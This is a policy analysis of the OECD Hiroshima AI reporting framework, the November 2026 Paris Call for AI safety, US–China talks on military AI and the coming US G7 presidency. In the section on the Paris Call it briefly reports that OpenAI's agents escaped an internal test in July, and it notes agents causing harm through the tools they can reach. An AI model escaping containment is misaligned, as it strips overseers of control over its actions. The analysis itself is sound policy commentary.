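The most detailed results concern AI agents. Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi, writing for the OECD on 1 December, found that 26 of the 31 organisations in the October batch build or deploy them. The scale ranges from a handful of internal research agents to agent features in thousands of product releases, and the uses include customer service, legal research and healthcare.

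| Among the 26 organisations that build or deploy agents | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents | 20 | 77% |
| Describe how they handle agents in risk management over a system's life | 16 | 62% |
| Describe assessing the whole system around the model | 8 | 31% |

The last row matters most for the kind of accident that happened in 2026. An agent causes harm through what it can reach, such as tools, stored data, other people's computers and other agents, so testing the model alone can miss these risks. The organisations that assess the whole system describe methods such as architecture reviews and threat modelling (working out in advance how an attacker or a malfunction could get through). One of them, with fewer than ten employees, examines which connectors and tools each AI product can reach and "what it could do without human action".

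If a firm that small can do it, size is a weak excuse for the others. But the totals do not identify the other eighteen organisations. A metro operator that has not mapped the connections of its one customer-service agent is a small worry compared with a developer that has not done so for agents it releases to millions of people, yet each counts once in the total. A researcher could split the figures by role in an afternoon, and that breakdown would be far more useful than the average.

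### Why the companies came back

The White House did not visibly ask any company to file in 2025 or 2026, but it did not obstruct filing either. American officials had accepted favourable wording about the framework in Montreal in December 2025 and again in Paris in May 2026, so companies could file without defying the administration. Relations with the administration do not seem to have much affected whether companies filed. The list assigns Anthropic's second report to the second quarter of 2026, which would put it in or close to June, the month in which the administration forced the company to take its best models offline.

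The companies had four plausible reasons to report: the reports cost little to produce, companies can reuse documents that the law requires, customers in Japan want to see the reports, and reporting helps a company's reputation. All four probably contribute, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Even a 60-page report is little work for a company of Microsoft's size, and the first-round page counts give little sign that effort drove organisations away. The 15 returning organisations that Bogen and colleagues measured had written 22 pages on average in 2025, and the nine that dropped out had written 19, but the averages are the same without Microsoft. Microsoft, with the longest report of all, and Anthropic, with one of the shortest, both came back. Organisation size gives weak evidence that effort did matter, since 12 of the 18 large organisations in that count returned but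 only three of the six smaller ones did. Page count is a crude measure of effort, though, and six organisations are very few.

Reporting took little effort, so even a slight motive could be enough for a company to do it, but this doesn't explain what the motive was. The second report still took some work, because the new questions required companies to write new answers instead of resubmitting the old text with new dates.

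The **legal reuse** explanation has good support at first sight. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'* (Hersey, 2025) identified an emphasis on EU legislation as one of the trends in the first-round reports. The new form includes the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice among the documents a company can say it follows, and nearly half of the questions align at least partly with EU rules. Anthropic uses one body of text for a Californian law and three voluntary pledges. Its website lists the Hiroshima Code as a "related commitment", next to two promises made at the Seoul AI summit, in the same section as its framework for complying with that law.

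But the companies that didn't file had the same material. Meta and xAI, like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published fuller safety frameworks as deadlines under American and European law approached in 2026, but neither filed a report with the OECD. IBM signed the EU's code in full and has never sent the OECD a report, while Salesforce, which is not on the EU's list of signatories, has sent two. So legal duties are neither sufficient nor necessary for a company to file. They also came too late to explain the start of the scheme, because the first reports from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce appeared before the EU's duties for advanced models took effect and before California passed its law. They do make a second or third report easier to produce for a company that already wanted to file.

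Customers in Japan may have given American companies a reason to file, but the evidence for this is mostly circumstantial. Japan promotes the scheme, the large American filers all joined its Partners' Community, and companies that sell to businesses said in 2025 that their customers ask about testing and risk. However, two Japanese companies that sell in Japan, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, pledged to file and had not done so by the end of November. If Japanese buyers were checking the OECD's list before signing contracts, SoftBank at least would have had a strong reason to keep its entry up to date.

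Companies themselves prefer to cite reputation and influence as their reason for reporting. In July 2026 Paula Goldman, the Salesforce executive responsible for ethical use, published *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* on the OECD's website. Salesforce sells AI agents to other businesses, and Goldman argued that trust matters more as agents spread. She called fragmented regulation "the real threat" and noted that Salesforce had contributed to the second version of the reporting form.

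Microsoft takes a similar position. IT Brief Australia reported that the company had worked in an informal OECD-led task force on the new version, as part of an effort to make reports usable across organisations and countries. Microsoft already publishes its own yearly account, the *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), so it hardly needs the OECD to publish, but taking part gives it a say in a common format. A company that faces disclosure rules in Brussels, Sacramento and Tokyo would much rather meet the same requirements in all three, and helping to design the OECD's format is a way to influence those requirements.

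These statements are somewhat unreliable because Goldman was writing in a series that promotes the framework, and few executives would say publicly that they filed because it was easy. Helping to write the form does not fully explain why companies filed either, since Meta worked on the first version and never filed.

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications notes that companies that filed in 2025 also found the exercise useful internally, but the benefit would probably be smaller the second time.

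### Evidence that would separate the causes

The four explanations have different implications, some of which would be easy to test. The simplest test is to compare the wording of a company's 2026 report with the documents it published for the EU and California. Long identical passages would support the reuse explanation. Answers written specially for the OECD would suggest that the company values that audience.

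If companies file because customers want the reports, Japanese companies and ministries should be asking suppliers for a Hiroshima report in tenders and questionnaires, and American sales staff should be sending it to them. If companies file for their reputation, they should publicise their filings and care how the reports look after bad publicity. OpenAI's second report offers a test of the reputation explanation. It is dated the third quarter, when the Hugging Face attack took place, and the OECD now requires organisations to describe how they use incident reports to update their risk assessments. A company filing for its reputation would have good reason to answer that question carefully.

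Interviewing the people at Meta, xAI and Mistral who decided against filing, or kept putting it off, could also help. Half an hour with them would probably teach more than another round of interviews with companies that filed, which researchers already talked to in 2025. Bogen and colleagues did write survey questions for organisations that knew the framework and had chosen not to submit, but researchers were the largest group among their respondents.

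The OECD could test whether companies keep reporting because it takes little effort by making the form more demanding. It could ask each organisation to name an outside auditor and say which answers the auditor had checked, as Bogen and colleagues proposed in January 2026. Companies that file because customers or regulators read the reports should accept this, since an audited report is worth more to those readers, but companies that file because it takes only a few days of somebody's time would start to drop out. The OECD left the question out of the new form and may not have wanted to risk finding this out with the American fee apparently unpaid and 35 pledges outstanding. My guess is that ease of filing explains more of the American companies' continued reporting than they admit, but the present form cannot test this.

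## Autumn 2026: the Paris Call, US talks with China and the next G7 chair

On 9 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in a French meeting on AI safety, but the United States did not sign the meeting's declaration. Eleven days later he announced an understanding with China on military AI that neither government had published. France, still chairing the G7, was by then collecting signatures for a text that did not need American consent. The United States was dealing directly with China and was due to take over the G7 presidency in January 2027.

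### What the Paris Call contains

Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on international cooperation. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 50 people took part in person or by video, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. The official text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists the Hiroshima Process and the Evian summit among the efforts that led to it.

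The signatories promise a common framework for testing the most advanced models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository for them. This would fill a gap, since few companies gave test scores in their first Hiroshima reports. But the full text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), does not assign anyone to run the repository. It also does not mention the OECD, which already runs a public website for company reports.

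Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent testers only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. A company that already lets a government institute test its models can keep this promise without changing anything, and one that allows no outside tests can argue that they would not be appropriate. Elsewhere in the text, all the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, backed by independent evaluation. This commitment is more strongly worded, but it has little effect in a country without such standards.

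Developers were more definite about shutting models down. They voluntarily promised mechanisms to stop any model within their control, including during training and internal use. That promise would cover an internal test like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from in July, but lawyers still dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers such tests.

The signatories want to agree on how to classify incidents and to share timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control and early signs of serious harm. Companies and governments could share this information among themselves or with each other. But the signatories did not create a channel for it, and see value only in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The Paris Call sets no time limit for reporting an incident, unlike the EU's Code of Practice.

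### Who signed, and the disagreement over Japan and Britain

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. So did four civil society groups, including LawZero and SaferAI.

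The Dutch government published a different list the next morning. It adds Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, and leaves out Sakana AI.

| G7 participant | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Signed | Signed | Host of the meeting |
| Canada | Signed | Signed | – |
| Japan | Not listed | Signed | Ziegler reports that the prime minister did not sign |
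| United Kingdom | Not listed | Signed | The government's statement does not mention signing |
| Germany | Not listed | Not listed | – |
| Italy | Not listed | Not listed | – |
| European Union | Not listed | Not listed | – |
| United States | Not listed | Not listed | Bessent took part |

Canada noted that the declaration was still open to new endorsements, so the three extra governments could have joined overnight. But late additions would not explain why Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, is missing from the Dutch list. Stanciuc still counted six governments on the evening of 10 November. The next day, a small German-language news site about Japan reported that Sanae Takaichi had not signed (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*). Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) covers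 her speech, in which she called international cooperation essential, but does not mention a signature.

There is less evidence about Britain. In *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, thanks Macron and offers the expertise of the AI Security Institute. The text does not mention signing, but this proves little because it was published about two hours before the Élysée published the declaration. Japan probably did not sign, and it is unclear whether Britain did. The EU did not sign as a bloc, although three of its members signed.

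Of the G7 governments, only France and Canada are therefore certain to have signed the French presidency's most ambitious text on advanced AI. Macron found it much easier to gather support for protecting children. Dozens of countries signed a separate declaration on child protection on 10 November, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026).

The list of companies that signed the Call is more impressive. Four of the ten (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI) had also filed Hiroshima reports in 2026, which takes far more work than signing because companies must answer 31 questions. Mistral signed too, but by the end of November it had not delivered the report it had promised the OECD.

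Google and Meta did not sign, and neither appears to have explained why. Google's absence is more surprising, because it had filed a Hiroshima report and signed the EU's Code of Practice in full, which binds it to more than the Paris Call would, so it is unlikely to object to safety commitments in general. Meta had done neither. It might dislike the Call's passage on people who strip the safeguards from openly released models, since it has released open models itself, but Mistral, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs also distribute open models and they signed.

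The United States gave no public reason either. It reportedly objected to the wording on diversity and the environment in the 2025 Paris statement, but that does not explain this refusal, because the Paris Call barely mentions either subject. The administration may have objected to national oversight of developers, or to the passage on legal responsibility for large-scale cross-border damage. Or it may simply have preferred not to sign a French text. In May it had accepted a declaration in which the G7 acknowledged many of the same dangers but asked much less of companies.

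### Does the Call lack teeth?

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA criticized the Call as weak because the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Such limits would require every developer to add safeguards or stop at the same level of danger. At present each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them alone, as Anthropic did with its safety policy. CeSIA campaigns for stricter rules, but the Call's text supports its criticism. The text includes no deadlines, thresholds or penalties, and it creates no body to check whether signatories keep their promises.

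The organisers do not seem to have answered CeSIA directly. The closest thing to a defence is Macron's statement that day that he had obtained commitments from everyone on independent evaluation, incident alerts and the responsibility of developers. "Everyone" is an exaggeration, because the American treasury secretary took part but his government did not sign. The declaration describes a more modest aim, to "lay the necessary foundations" for the safe adoption of AI. This is partly reasonable, since governments cannot enforce a common limit until they can measure models in the same way, and the testing network that Britain coordinates is still learning how. But the declaration could still have included a date for when the framework or the repository would be ready, without which nobody can tell whether the signatories are moving slowly or have broken their promise.

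### Washington's talks with Beijing

The United States was meanwhile discussing AI risk with China, the one major AI power outside both the G7 and the OECD. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could matter if an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other and the victim took it for a deliberate attack. The signatories of the Paris Call, which included neither the United States nor China, wanted governments to share similar warnings.

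Trump and Xi held their third summit of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but he did not define it. The agenda also included about $60 billion in tariff reductions, Chinese purchases of American farm products and oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

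Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, when he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, reported that he counted this among the trip's major achievements. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". "SI" stands for superintelligence, the administration's preferred term for advanced AI.

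The first phrase would require a person to take part in every military decision in which AI has a role, down to a drone choosing its route, while the second would let AI act alone in anything short of a major operation. Armies would have to organise quite differently depending on which one the leaders meant, and no text exists to settle it. Voice of America noted that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. In China's account, as Catherine Thorbecke describes it in *The AI arms race has a new front*, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is broader and vaguer than either of Bessent's versions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

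Bessent may have described a private agreement accurately, and officials may write it down later. Until they do, the Shenzhen understanding is weaker evidence of a commitment than the Paris Call, which has a published text that its signatories can be held to.

### Retrenchment, or a turn to bilateral deals?

These talks are the best argument that the United States changed how it conducts AI diplomacy rather than withdrawing from it. Chinese companies cannot file Hiroshima reports, and no G7 text binds China. If the greatest danger is an accident or a race between the two leading AI powers, direct communication between them could do more good than another declaration among allies. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, which suggests that the administration accepts some shared limits even with a rival.

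Two-country talks also suit Washington because it dislikes being outvoted, as its diplomats often were in UN bodies in 2025. But it has not given up on small groups altogether. It accepted the G7 ministers' texts in Montreal and Paris, and in mid-November it joined Japan, Britain and others in an effort to strengthen AI supply chain security (*Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security*, 2026).

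Other G7 members were also making bilateral deals, so such deals do not by themselves prove retrenchment. Japan and Germany agreed on 28 October to set up a high-level dialogue on AI, according to News On Japan's *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework*. Britain and Canada had renewed their AI security partnership two weeks earlier, and it may also come to include staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Mark Carney had argued in January for this kind of shifting coalition.

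The case for calling this retrenchment rests on what the United States stopped doing, which apparently included paying its OECD fee. A conversation with Xi does not replace that money, and it deals with other matters. The Shenzhen understanding may benefit soldiers and diplomats, but it provides no information about how OpenAI or Google tests a model, which the Hiroshima Process was meant to do.

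Recent history also suggests that the United States can talk to China without neglecting the OECD. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Biden's officials promoted the Hiroshima Code abroad that same year. So the bilateral talks show where the current administration's interest lies, but they cannot explain the unpaid fee or the missing support for the reporting framework.

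Bilateral deals are also easily caught up in other disputes, as Britain found with the Technology Prosperity Deal. An understanding with China is at least as exposed, because it is being discussed alongside tariffs, soybeans and chip exports. "Retrenchment" still describes American money and support for the G7 and the OECD, while American attention has moved elsewhere.

### The American presidency in 2027

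Under the usual rotation, the United States takes over the G7 presidency from France on 1 January 2027. In early December there was no clear public sign of its plans for AI. Its record suggests it would put energy, supply chains, exports and security ahead of the conduct of developers. It joined GPAI during its last presidency, in 2020, which is somewhat encouraging.

An American chair could leave the Hiroshima Process off the agenda entirely. Most of the Process would survive, because other bodies run it.

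| Part of the Hiroshima Process | Who keeps it going | If the G7 chair ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Conduct | The G7 members together | Stays in place, but nobody updates it |
| Reporting framework | The OECD | Continues while the OECD has money and companies file |
| Friends Group and Partners' Community | Japan | Continue, with a further meeting in Japan's budget request for fiscal 2027 |
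| Friends Group Action Plan | Volunteers | The first year ends in March 2027, and members decide what follows |
| Talks on comparing risk assessments | G7 digital ministers, with the OECD and the testing network | Probably stall in the G7, though the network could carry on |
| Yearly endorsement by ministers | The chair | Stops |

The leaders' statement on growth at the Evian summit left out the Hiroshima Process, but companies went on filing reports. Ministers had praised the framework shortly before, so this was only a small test of whether companies need G7 endorsement. Still, few seem to file because a summit mentions them. A full year without any G7 endorsement would hurt recruitment more. France brought in most of the newcomers in 2026 by pressing its own companies, and an American chair with no interest in the scheme would not press Meta or xAI to join.

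Active US opposition would do more damage than neglect. The United States could not repeal the Code by itself, because the consensus rule that lets it block new texts also applies to repealing old ones. It could do more harm at the OECD in Paris, where the next two-year budget also begins in January 2027 and the United States has a vote in the Council that approves it. If it objected to AI work or left its fees unpaid for another year, it would threaten funding for the staff who publish the reports. Japan's yearly payment to the OECD is far too small to cover the gap.

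Governments that want to keep AI risk on the agenda can raise it in other forums in 2027. Takaichi told the Paris meeting that Japan hoped to host an AI summit soon. Britain will chair the G20, and Burnham has said that AI will be at the top of its agenda, along with work on international standards. Agreement will be harder to reach in the G20 than in the G7 because the G20 includes the United States and China. But G20 leaders endorsed AI principles based on the OECD's in 2019, during Trump's first term. Britain is also next in line for the G7 presidency, in 2028, and could then take up whatever the United States had set aside.
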